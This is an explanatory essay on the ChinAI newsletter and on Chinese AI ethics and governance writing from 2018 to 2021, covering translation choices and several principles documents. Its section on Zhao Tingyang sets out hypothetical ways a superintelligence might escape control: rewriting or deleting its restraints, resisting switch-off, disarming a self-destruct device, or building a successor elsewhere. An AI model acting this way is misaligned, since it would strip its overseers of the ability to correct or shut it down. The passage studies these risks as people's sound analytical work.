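# ChinAI's translations of Chinese writing on AI ethics, safety and governance, 2018 to 2025

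## What ChinAI is and how it chooses and translates texts

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence and comments on it. Ding started it in 2018 as a graduate student at Oxford and had reached issue 365 by July 2026. Its subjects include chips, start-ups, industrial policy, and the ethics, safety and governance of AI. On ethics, safety and governance, Ding has covered texts as different as an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and a state think tank's reports on testing large language models. The newsletter has more than 14,000 subscribers, according to a biography of Ding at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China.

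Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at three, when his parents began graduate school at the University of Iowa. They sent him to Chinese school for three hours every weekend, and he later majored in Chinese at the university before going to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. About three years into the newsletter, he described how it began in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. A new research group at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was looking for interns and preferred people who knew Chinese. Ding applied, began a report on China's AI development, and kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.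 He translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them. The emails became weekly and then turned into a newsletter.

Ding wanted to correct an imbalance in how much Chinese and English readers see of each other's writing on AI. He set out the argument after the newsletter's first year, in an article that the news site TechNode republished. When an English-language report on the malicious use of AI comes out, or the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI announce a result, Chinese outlets translate and analyse it within a day or two. Very little Chinese writing is translated into English. Ding thought this was one reason why Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI. He gave as an example an essay by Li Guofei, a well-known figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li reported that the company's customer data was scattered across departments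 that treated it as their own, and that "pitifully few" of its engineers worked only on improving algorithms. At the time, English readers were seeing headlines about Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley.

In the same article, Ding objected on moral grounds to the claim that Chinese people do not care about privacy, calling it "absolutely dehumanizing". He allowed that Chinese notions of privacy may differ from Western ones, but pointed to philosophers, data protection officers and ordinary internet users who did care. He gave examples of the asymmetry but did not try to measure it. TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76* (2019) notes that Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had pointed out the same asymmetry years before.

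### How an issue comes together

Most issues have one main text, which Ding calls the feature translation. He explains where it comes from and why it matters, gives a few takeaways with quotations, and links to a separate document with the longer English version. A short list of other recommended reading follows. The format was looser in the first year, and in *ChinAI Newsletter #14* (2018) Ding wrote that he would devote a whole issue to a translation he thought particularly important.

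The linked document is usually the full text, but not always. In January 2026, for example, Ding translated the first half of a slide version of a CAICT report on AI governance and asked for volunteers to help with the complete report. Either way, the email contains only his selection from the text, so it is worth opening the document before relying on a takeaway.

At first Ding did nearly all the work himself. In issue 73 of ChinAI (2019), he explained that he had stopped because he learned from severe neck pain the year before that he could not "churn out 10,000 word translations every week anymore". By then more than 100 people were paying for the newsletter. Ding runs it on what he calls a tipping model, in which everyone receives the same issues and subscriptions help pay contributors. Issue 73 carried an anonymous contributor's report from a conference in Beijing, followed by Ding's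 more sceptical remarks.

Ding had also begun to look for people to check his work. For *ChinAI #61*, in August 2019, he and a first-time contributor, Ryan Soh, translated a newspaper commentary against the overuse of social credit blacklists, which list people whom Chinese authorities judge untrustworthy. Jeremy Daum of Yale's China law centre and Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, looked over the translations, and Ahmed also reviewed Ding's analysis. Contributors sometimes write the analysis too, so not every judgement in ChinAI is Ding's. For *ChinAI #308* (2025), Marianne Lu supplied both the translation and the takeaways, which Ding lightly edited.

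The other large change is that readers now help pick the text. In issues titled "Around the Horn", after an American sports programme, Ding gives short previews of ten Chinese articles from roughly the past week, and readers vote by email or in the comments for the next feature translation. Votes from paying subscribers "count a little more", according to issue 326 of ChinAI. The ten candidates in that issue included two CAICT reports on data, a field test of facial recognition at tourist sites, and a long article about an ice factory in a heatwave. Ding still draws up the list, and he says any of the ten would have made a good feature, but he does not control the result. The CAICT governance report of January 2026 won its vote overwhelmingly, although Ding admitted in issue 343 that he was cheering for an article called "The People who Resist AI". Readers were still voting in July 2026,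 when the options in issue 365 included CAICT's latest safety tests of AI agents.

### The institutions and the other translators

Four institutions recur in the issues on ethics, safety and governance. CAICT, which co-wrote the book that started Ding translating, also evaluates AI models. For that reason, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists it among the Chinese bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) brings CAICT together with companies. AIIA and CAICT collaborate on the AI Safety Benchmark, a recurring set of model tests that Ding follows in issue 315 of ChinAI. Beijing's science commission and the government of the city's Haidian district set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research body, in November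 2018, and it released the Beijing AI Principles in 2019. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the national ministry for research policy, supported BAAI's founding, as did leading universities and companies.

These bodies are closely tied to the government. The CAICT report in issue 343 has four authors, affiliated with CAICT itself, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The term "think tank" can suggest more distance from the state than these affiliations support.

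DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University, has also published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017, with an emphasis on laws and official documents. ChinAI and DigiChina have shared work. Part of Tan's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018), a lecture by a professor of computer vision to the standing committee of China's legislature, appeared in ChinAI before the translators finished it for DigiChina.

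Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Ding was a research fellow in 2019, translates whole documents. A list by CSET (2023) includes seven full-length white papers. One of them, CAICT's white paper on trustworthy AI, was published in Chinese in July 2021, and CSET's English translation followed less than seven weeks later. Other translations take far longer. The Chinese government's guidelines on AI standards date from July 2024, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot* dates the English translation to October 2025. The *Snapshot* also reports that China's standards body has often withheld the full text of new generative AI safety standards for months.

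Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, publishes a digest that is more useful than ChinAI for keeping up with Chinese safety policy. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), an issue much longer than usual, covers official speeches, company commitments, plans for technical standards and research papers from January to March 2025. Concordia AI was still sending out numbered briefs in September 2026. CSET is the better source for the exact wording of a standard. ChinAI translates magazine essays, commentaries and industry blog posts that the other two would have little reason to translate, and Ding explains why he thinks each one deserves attention.

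### Anquan: safety, security or both

Ding is modest about his translations. In issue 258 of ChinAI, in 2024, he compared them to the soup noodles at a hole-in-the-wall shop. That issue featured an essay by a Chinese translator on the errors of machine translation. One of her examples was a study that found "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. A commenter online took this to mean that there was some evidence, though not much, but in academic English the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Google Translate and ChatGPT made the same mistake.

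The word *anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". English writing on AI policy tends to use "safety" for accidents and unintended system behavior, and "security" for attackers, theft and threats to the state. The translator has to choose one, and English readers may take from it a meaning the Chinese author did not intend.

The Chinese text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the news site Huanqiu carried as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), uses the word *anquan* in both item 8 and item 10. The English version on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates it as "security" in item 8, which names "security, industry and ethics" as key areas for technical standards, and as "safety" in the heading of item 10, "Advancing the governance of AI safety". If the two English words were swapped, item 10 would be about "the governance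 of AI security", which sounds like a programme against hackers and hostile states, and item 8 would seem to be about unreliable machines. The measures under item 10 would fit either heading, since they include data protection and emergency response as well as making AI systems easier to interpret. In one clause, the official translators added the words "AI safety" where the Chinese mentions only sharing information about threats.

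Readers can infer a lot from such a word choice. The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the aim of making AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang noted that earlier statements had used "safety" for the same Chinese word, and suggested that the switch could indicate a turn towards more pragmatic policy concerns. That may be right, but the corresponding list in the 2025 plan opens with "safety" again, and a change of translator would explain the switch equally well.

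CSET faced this problem when it translated a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title. CSET's translators preferred "safety" in most places because they thought the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. Even so, their translation titles one subsection "Data Source Safety" and the next "Data Content Security".

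The standard's appendix of 31 risks opens with content that violates "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power, which an English reader would not expect from either "safety" or "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the later, final standards as a warning against assuming that Chinese and Western officials mean the same thing by AI safety. Those standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. China Media Project argues that the regime's political security has priority among the risks, although the standards also cover protection of users. This is a strong reason for caution about official rules, but a weaker guide to what an individual philosopher or engineer means by *anquan*, which depends on the passage.

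As a compromise, Ding sometimes prints both "safety" and "security", as in the title of issue 343, "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". The slash is ugly and readers must work out which sense applies, but it keeps them from assuming that the Chinese authors had already chosen one. Elsewhere in the same issue, he uses a single word, writing "AI security risks" when the subject is tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions and "AI Safety benchmark" for CAICT's tests.

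### Whose views the newsletter can represent

Ding picks ten texts that interest him from his usual sources, and a self-selected group of English-language readers, some of whose votes count more than others, chooses among them. This is a poor way to survey Chinese opinion. The bias may well favour texts about AI risk, since Ding started the newsletter among researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and presented its findings at an effective altruism conference in 2019. AI risk was a central interest of the institute and is also a concern of the effective altruism movement. A run of ChinAI issues on safety could therefore reflect a change in subscribers' concerns as easily as a change in China.

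Issue 61 shows how far a translated text can differ from public opinion. Ding expected the text's open criticism of the blacklists to surprise his readers, and it was good evidence that a Chinese newspaper could publish such criticism. He later added notes to the issue citing a 2019 survey of 2,209 people across China by the political scientist Genia Kostka. Eighty per cent approved of social credit systems, somewhat or strongly, and one per cent disapproved.

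Ding's answer is in his description of the *ChinAI Newsletter*, where he writes that it "bets" that the people who know most about many of these questions are Chinese people writing in Chinese, whether for government departments, think tanks, newspapers or their own online channels. A representative sample would suit that purpose poorly, since an investor with sources inside Tencent is a better source on Tencent's algorithms than a thousand randomly chosen citizens. This is a good answer for questions about what informed people in China know and argue, but it doesn't help with questions about how many others agree with them. For those, Ding has to turn to other kinds of text, such as the reports he has translated from the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, whose surveys of thousands of Chinese adults found that a very large majority opposed the sharing of facial data.

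Ding sometimes chooses a text for its influence rather than its expertise. Issue 308 carried Lu's translation of an editorial in the *Beijing Cultural Review* that contrasted American "runaway tech capital" with the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The editorial had won its vote by the widest margin Ding had seen. He thought some of its comparisons "overly crude" but ran it because the journal is influential among Chinese intellectuals and he wanted his readers to know how they saw things.

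## Essays and a standards paper on AI risk, 2018 to early 2019

*The Bostrom of China?* (2018), issue 14 of ChinAI, is devoted entirely to a long essay on AI risk by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The title refers to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend shared the essay with him. A professor of political philosophy then told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Zhao is best known there for his theory of Tianxia ("all under heaven"), which turns an old Chinese idea into a proposal for a single world political order.

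### Zhao's near-term worries

Zhao had four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. He distinguished the car paradox from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Ding left Zhao's reasons to the linked translation, but one clear difference is that a carmaker has to write a rule in advance for every car it sells, whereas the bystander makes a single choice about strangers. The carmaker's rule may sacrifice the buyer, so people might approve of the rule and still refuse to buy the car.

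On unemployment, Ding highlighted Zhao's remarks on how Marx failed to predict high technology. Zhao returned to the subject in a later essay, for a volume the Berggruen Institute compiled after two years of discussions among Chinese philosophers. There he expects mass unemployment to be temporary, because earlier technological revolutions created new jobs in services and knowledge work. He worries more that people will lose the experience of labour, and with it much of what gives life meaning. His argument about estrangement undermines his forecast about jobs. He imagines a technical system that provides every service people want, so that they stop needing one another and lose interest in one another. Such a system would also eliminate the new service jobs.

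Ding lists AI weapons without comment.

### Why Zhao fears superintelligence

Zhao regards superintelligence as an existential risk, and his later writing explains why. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) argues that the danger lies in self-consciousness, by which he means a system's capacity to reflect on its own rules and replace them. He does not consider great ability dangerous in itself, because every useful machine outdoes people at something, and a program that can beat anyone at the board game Go threatens nobody.

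Zhao thinks that present-day computers lack this capacity. They work out what follows from their rules, as a formal system in mathematics does, but cannot question the rules themselves. A machine that could might invent a language as versatile as human language and use it to redefine any program meant to restrain it. It would then put its own interests first.

Zhao thinks that teaching the machine human values would make matters worse, because hostility between people comes from their desires and values. People disagree about values, so the machine would oppose anyone who did not share the ones it had learned. If its makers installed a moral code that served only humans, it would treat the code as a virus and delete it. Even if a superintelligence were kind, people would have created their own ruler and lost control of their existence. Zhao therefore counts the loss of human sovereignty,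 like extinction, as an existential harm.

Zhao's emphasis on self-consciousness is the weakest part of the argument. Programs routinely rewrite other programs, and can rewrite themselves, without any inner life. Bostrom's argument does not require self-consciousness either, because a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes a similar view in a book that Zhao has endorsed. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Yang considers "autonomous logic" the greatest threat and thinks that even a system with the right values could cause disaster by carrying out human goals without limit. If Bostrom and Yang are right, Zhao's test would classify some very dangerous systems as harmless.

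### Energy, a self-destruct device and Tianxia

Ding picks out three of the conditions that Zhao sets for living safely with superintelligence. One is boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and machines need not compete for it. This assumes that a machine's demand is limited, but a system with an open-ended goal might use as much energy as it could get, and it would also need land and metals. Abundant energy would also leave in place a cause of war that Zhao himself identifies. He traces war to the desire for power as well as to scarcity, and points out that power and status lose their value once everyone has them.

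Zhao also wants a kind of bomb inside the AI system that destroys it if it tries to modify its programming. In the later essay he names the device after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Zhao hopes to exploit a similar blind spot, so that even a self-reflective machine could not disarm the device, and any command to delete it would set it off. The analogy is loose, because Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, and a machine can erase code without proving anything about it.

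The device also poses practical difficulties. A learning system constantly changes itself, so the designers would have to separate permitted learning from forbidden rewriting. A system could also build a successor elsewhere without changing its own program. Zhao himself adds that a reflective machine might crack the device, or that a deranged one might destroy itself after people had come to depend on it for survival. He calls the device a "philosophical fancy" and concludes that humans could not write a foolproof program.

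Zhao nonetheless kept the idea for several years. His 2022 book still calls for self-destruct mechanisms, according to Xuejian Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, writes that the "Gödel bomb" was a thought experiment and that its proposer has abandoned it. Yang's abstract does not name the proposer, but the description fits Zhao. Yang instead proposes that a superintelligence take "humans as ends" as its supreme principle and shut itself down when told to, without talking people out of the order or copying itself. Zhao's objection to installed values applies here too, since a machine that can rewrite itself can remove that principle.

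A switch outside the machine would avoid some of these problems. *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026), a Chinese computing paper that is not a reply to Zhao, distinguishes cases where engineers can prove beforehand that a system is safe, cases where they can only discover afterwards that it is unsafe, and still harder cases where they may never discover it. The paper recommends relying less on proof in advance and more on control while systems run, through isolation, limited permissions, the ability to undo changes and a "civilization-level" kill switch. Someone would still have to notice the danger in time and be willing to use the switch.

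Zhao's remaining condition is political. He argues that individually rational choices do not add up to a rational choice for humanity, and that ethical criticism has little force once capital, technology and power combine. He therefore proposes a Tianxia system, with a world constitution and a global power that could restrain dangerous technologies. Its members would put avoiding mutual harm ahead of maximising their own gains, and any improvement for one member would have to come with an improvement for all.

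Governments would already need the cooperation that such a system is supposed to create in order to found it. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, Zhao himself describes a world of growing anarchy, heading towards "a failed world order". He also fears that a privileged class will monopolise technologies for longer life and higher intelligence and shut everyone else out. Such a class could capture a world authority over technology, which would be the most valuable thing for it to control.

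Xuejian Zhou reports Zhao's claim that only a Tianxia system can manage technological risk, and hopes such a system would work in practice as well as in theory. "Only" is too strong, because states agreed to ban chemical weapons and destroyed their declared stockpiles without a world government, although software is much easier to hide than a chemical plant. In the later essay, Zhao does allow that one measure, prohibiting all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection, would be completely safe.

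### Zhou Zhihua: stay away from strong AI

Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist who runs a laboratory at Nanjing University, came to a similar conclusion. Ding reported in his April 2019 TechNode article that Zhou had written a piece for the China Computer Federation arguing that AI researchers should stay away from strong AI, or artificial general intelligence, even if it is possible. Zhou had worked on AI for more than 20 years when Nanjing University published a profile of him. In it he associates strong AI with science fiction films and treats it as a separate area of research.

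The words "even if" make Zhou's position stronger than the common view that strong AI was too far off to bother with. People who held that view had to reconsider it as systems improved, but Zhou's advice would still apply.

This advice is hard to follow, though. Researchers may not know which work leads to strong AI, because a system can become more general while they are trying to make it better at ordinary tasks. Zhao's point about individual and collective rationality also applies, since a laboratory that holds back leaves the work to laboratories that do not.

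Other Chinese scientists preferred to prepare for strong AI. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed making models interpretable, strictly limiting their basic values and training more researchers in strong AI. Their plan relies on installed values, which Zhao distrusts. Zhou's advice makes most sense if everyone follows it at once. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, nearly a thousand scientists from around the world signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a pause in work on superintelligence.

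### The 2018 standardization white paper

The white paper addresses more immediate problems. More than 30 academic and industry organisations wrote it under the supervision of the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute. Ding translated its parts on safety, ethics, privacy and the role of standards for DigiChina's *Excerpts from China’s ‘White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization’* (2018).

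On safety, the drafters note that an AI system, once running, makes decisions without further instructions, and that its designers may not be able to predict the risks. Unlike nuclear technology, they say, AI doesn't require expensive infrastructure. Anyone with the right skills can make an AI product anywhere, and regulators will struggle to track its spread. The drafters therefore want developers to give systems goals that agree with the interests and morals of "most humans", which researchers now call value alignment. They do not explain what should happen when people disagree, which was one of Zhao's reasons for rejecting the approach. They also want clear legal duties for developers, manufacturers, service providers and users.

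The ethics section's two main principles are that AI should serve human welfare and that someone should be liable when it does harm. The drafters give the example of a university that trains an admissions algorithm on past decisions. If those decisions discriminated against women, the algorithm may repeat and worsen the bias. The drafters say people should be able to find out how and why a system reached a decision, partly so that they can assign liability. They would still let companies protect their core parameters as trade secrets, but they admit that the industry has not balanced secrecy with transparency. They also complain that engineers and design teams tend to ignore ethical issues.

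In the privacy section, which goes furthest, the drafters argue that AI makes it easy to infer things that people have chosen not to disclose, and to learn about their friends and relatives from their online behaviour. People cannot consent to giving away information they don't know they are revealing, so the drafters want the law to regulate the collection and use of data directly. They also warn that government departments and their staff could cause harm by misusing personal data. This warning from a state standards body supports Ding's objection to the idea that Chinese people do not care about privacy.

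The drafters also had commercial reasons for writing about ethics. They call standards "a key point in industrial competition" and say China is well behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips. They care about safety partly because people will not accept products they do not trust.

Self-driving cars are the only one of Zhao's four near-term worries to appear in the excerpts. The drafters mention the trolley problem, along with privacy worries about fingerprints on Apple phones, but not unemployment, estrangement, weapons or superintelligence. They ask how companies should build and sell AI and, unlike Zhao and Zhou Zhihua, never suggest leaving some kinds unbuilt. They want international rules too, but through agreement between existing states. Their account of the basic danger is more convincing than Zhao's, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to have consequences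 its designers did not foresee.

### Did these texts refute the belief that China had no debate?

Ding ended his summary of Zhao's essay by writing that it is a "fiction that there are no discussions of AI ethics happening in China", a line he borrowed from the American politician Marco Rubio but meant seriously. Zhao's essay is a serious discussion of the subject, so it alone disproves the claim, and the white paper is further evidence against it.

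The discussion began well before 2018. In a June 2015 column, Wang Weilian of Carnegie Mellon University asked whether the theory of a technological singularity was science or junk. He was responding to an American blog post on superintelligence that had spread widely on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, within weeks of its publication. In July 2017 the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui* printed a debate between humanities scholars and scientists about ethical "brakes" on AI.

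Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes another early example, a 2015 article in which the computer scientist Huang Tiejun found no fundamental barrier to a machine "superbrain" and wondered whether it would bring angels or devils. Logogram calls the belief that China has no conversation about AI risk "quite silly". Many of the statements the post quotes come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English, so they are unlikely to have been made to impress foreigners.

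None of this shows how common such concerns were. A survey could, but even the 1,032 valid questionnaires in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, came mainly from young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields.

Influence is just as hard to judge. Tan's 2018 lecture to the legislature's standing committee had AI's "social impact" in its title, which shows official interest in the subject but not that Zhao influenced it. His influence is easier to see among philosophers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, still use his idea of an "ontological event", one that changes the basis of human existence. Yet Yang (2025), in *ASI*, an earlier Fudan report, described those who think superintelligence feasible as a minority. The white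 paper had a standards body and more than 30 organisations behind it, which gave it a more direct route into practice. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 included a clause on superintelligence, though their drafters may not have read Zhao.

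## Principles, ethics norms and trustworthy AI, 2019 to 2021

The clause on superintelligence is the last of the fifteen Beijing AI Principles, which BAAI released in May 2019. By the end of September 2021, a committee of the science ministry (MOST) had followed with eight governance principles and a set of ethical norms, and CAICT had published a white paper on trustworthy AI. None of these four texts is a law, but they came from institutions, whereas Zhao and Zhou Zhihua had written under their own names. Foreign readers therefore searched the texts for clues to what the Chinese government would do about AI.

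### The Beijing AI Principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), contain seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text on the day of its release. The alliance involved Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). BAAI and China Daily date the release to 25 May. TechNode and DigiChina give 28 May, the day China Daily's English report appeared, so the later date may be when the news reached English readers.

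The principles are not binding, and the drafters present them as "an initiative". TechNode pointed out that the State Council, China's cabinet, had neither written nor endorsed them. TechNode thought MOST, which backs BAAI, had very likely approved the text, and it saw the principles as a step towards an official position.

Some of the fifteen principles are very general. Under "Do Good", for instance, developers should promote the progress of society and human civilisation. Others are more specific. People should have a reasonable way to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens. The drafters want caution about promoting applications that could have a huge effect on employment, one of Zhao's worries, and they want countries and companies to avoid a "malicious AI race". On risk control, they ask for "security" for data, "safety and security" for the AI system itself, and "safety"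 for its surroundings, which is a sensible way to handle the two meanings of *anquan*.

This wording is BAAI's own, because the principles came out with an official English version, as DigiChina (2019) noted in its June digest. Foreign readers could quote the drafters without relying on an outside translator, but the English is sometimes clumsy. For example, AI should not be used "to against, utilize or harm human beings", by which the drafters presumably meant to oppose, exploit or harm people.

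### Vague wording and mass surveillance

In its commentary, TechNode made the two most common complaints of 2019. It grouped the principles with the "fluffy, feel-good utterances" that other organisations had published, and asked for technical detail on how to build systems that meet them. It also found them hard to take seriously given China's mass surveillance. Alibaba had brought its smart city system to Shanghai that month, with 1,100 facial recognition cameras. In 2018, researchers with Chinese state funding published a paper on models that could identify a person's ethnicity. Packt Hub, a site for programmers, quoted critics who contrasted the principles with human rights abuses in Xinjiang.

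The first complaint applies to nearly every such list. TechNode itself thought the Beijing principles had more substance than those issued a few days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's text consisted of five one-sentence principles and five one-sentence suggestions to governments, and did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, also found the Beijing principles close to international ones in content but more applied. The drafters seem to have known their work was incomplete, since one principle calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields, but they did not say who should write them.

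The surveillance complaint is harder to answer. The drafters ask for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights" and make no exception for the police, which, taken literally, would rule out ethnic profiling. But the principles give a person under surveillance nobody to complain to. *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), by the law firm CMS, described the talk of privacy as easy to dismiss but still encouraging. MIT Technology Review went further and suggested that the principles might signal that Beijing was willing to rethink how it used AI.

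In June 2021, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, still found a large gap between principles and practice. MERICS argued that the Communist Party's leaders see no contradiction, because they rank national security and stability above privacy and individual rights. It concluded that genuine concern for AI ethics coexists with mass surveillance. This is more convincing than treating the principles as pure publicity, because Chinese regulators did restrict what companies could do with personal data, while leaving the government almost free to collect it.

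### Ding's doubts about BAAI

Ding covered the principles in issue 52 of ChinAI. Later in 2019, he wrote issue 73, *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, about the academy's first global conference, which about 1,500 people attended.

Ding asked what BAAI was contributing to technical research. Its dean, Huang Tiejun, had written about a machine "superbrain" in 2015. Huang said in his speech that the institute had released the world's largest dataset for object detection, the task of locating things in pictures. Ding pointed out that the paper introducing the dataset came from Megvii, a facial recognition company, and listed BAAI as one of three funders. He also asked why Megvii and the online retailer JD would set up joint laboratories with BAAI when they could work with a university. His "cynical take" was that BAAI mostly contributed public relations, which let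 bureaucrats believe they were doing exciting things with AI.

Ding exempted BAAI's work on ethics and safety from this criticism. That was a little generous, since publishing a list of principles is an easier way to get publicity than releasing a dataset. Zeng's involvement is the best argument for the exemption. He had started a project that collects AI principles from around the world, and TechNode thought his team's record was good reason to believe they meant what they wrote.

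In the same issue, Ding recommended the AI principles an advisory board had written for the US Department of Defense. Though he did not admire the military-industrial complex, he praised the 15-month study behind the principles, which included public listening sessions at universities. He also liked the 74-page supporting document, especially its attention to unintended escalation. He disclosed that he had taken part in one of the board's interview sessions. BAAI released its own principles six months after it was founded.

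### The science ministry's eight principles

On 17 June 2019, about three weeks after BAAI issued its principles, a committee of experts under MOST issued *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. MOST had set up the committee in March, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), which DigiChina published the day the principles came out. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee, and its other six members included Zeng, Huang and executives from JD and Megvii.

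MERICS called these principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to 2021. The committee asked everyone involved in AI development to follow them but set no penalties for breaking them.

The eight headings are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Under the last heading, the committee wants officials to keep adjusting the rules as the technology changes. Much of the content overlaps with BAAI's principles, including the warnings about bias and data monopolies. But the committee left out employment and added that international cooperation should fully respect "each country's principles and practices". A government could use that phrase to deflect foreign criticism of its surveillance.

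On privacy, the committee relies on people's right to know and to choose, with better ways to give and withdraw permission. The 2018 standardization white paper had already argued that consent is not enough. The committee also asks for limits and standards on collecting personal data, but does not say what they should be.

MERICS usefully warned European readers not to take familiar terms at face value. In its view, the reference to "human rights" does not endorse liberal democracy, and "societal security" means stability as the Party defines it. Its suggestion that "human-machine harmony" might point to plans to prepare society for more monitoring is less convincing. MERICS itself reports that Zeng had developed "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles" from the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, which is a simpler explanation for the phrase.

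DigiChina's translators wrote "safe/secure" for *anquan*, a compromise Ding sometimes uses too. A full translation was available from the first day, so ChinAI had little reason to produce another. It is unclear whether Ding discussed or linked to the eight principles.

### The trustworthy AI white paper

By the start of 2022, Chinese institutions had adopted different approaches to AI governance. Carnegie Endowment (2022) distinguished three. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote rules for online algorithms. MOST worked on ethics principles and on review boards inside companies and research institutions. CAICT developed tools for testing and certifying AI systems.

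CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out the thinking behind those tools. CAICT wrote it with JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the retailer JD.com, and published it that July. The paper creates no legal duties, but Matt Sheehan observed in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) that CAICT often represents the industry ministry's position.

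In the paper's framework, a trustworthy system has five characteristics. It is reliable and controllable, it is transparent and explainable, and it protects data. It is also clear who is responsible for it, and it serves different kinds of people. Sheehan translated the last characteristic as "diversity and inclusiveness", while CSET's English version has "diversity and tolerance". Sheehan's translation is better because "tolerance" suggests an attitude rather than a property of a system.

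CAICT and JD recommend wider use of several technical methods, including two that protect the data behind a model. In federated learning, phones, hospitals or companies each train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to the model, so nobody has to gather the data in one place. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise to a calculation, so that the result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record was in the data. Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the results less accurate. CSET describes both methods as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. They are most useful against attackers who want to recover personal information, and they do little to make a system fair or explain its decisions.

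The paper calls for more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI and for commercial AI insurance. Insurance could succeed where ethical appeals fail, because insurers that pay for accidents have a reason to charge careless companies more. But insurers need records of past failures to set prices, and courts need clear rules on liability. In 2021, few such records or rules existed for most uses of AI. Insurers would also want independent tests, which CAICT was well placed to supply, having launched its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme in April, three months before the paper came out.

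Sheehan found that the framework almost exactly matched one from the consulting firm Deloitte and was close to the OECD's definition. The authors were open about their interest in foreign work and included a survey of dozens of international initiatives, among them the G20's AI principles, European regulations, White House orders and projects at IBM. Sheehan saw this interest as an opportunity for foreign debates about privacy and surveillance to influence Chinese policymakers indirectly, even when direct American criticism failed. He did not expect such influence to stop the worst abuses.

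However, shared headings are limited evidence of shared aims. Two governments could both require "controllable" AI but disagree about who should control it. The preface opens with a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping cited both the interests of the people and national security as reasons to guard against AI's risks. The tests are more informative than the headings because a tester has to decide what counts as a failure. Sheehan expected the early evaluations to be crude and to improve over time.

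CSET translated the white paper, but no ChinAI issue on it can be found. Ding followed CAICT's later safety tests of large models, which were the subject of issue 351 in March 2026.

### The ethical norms of September 2021

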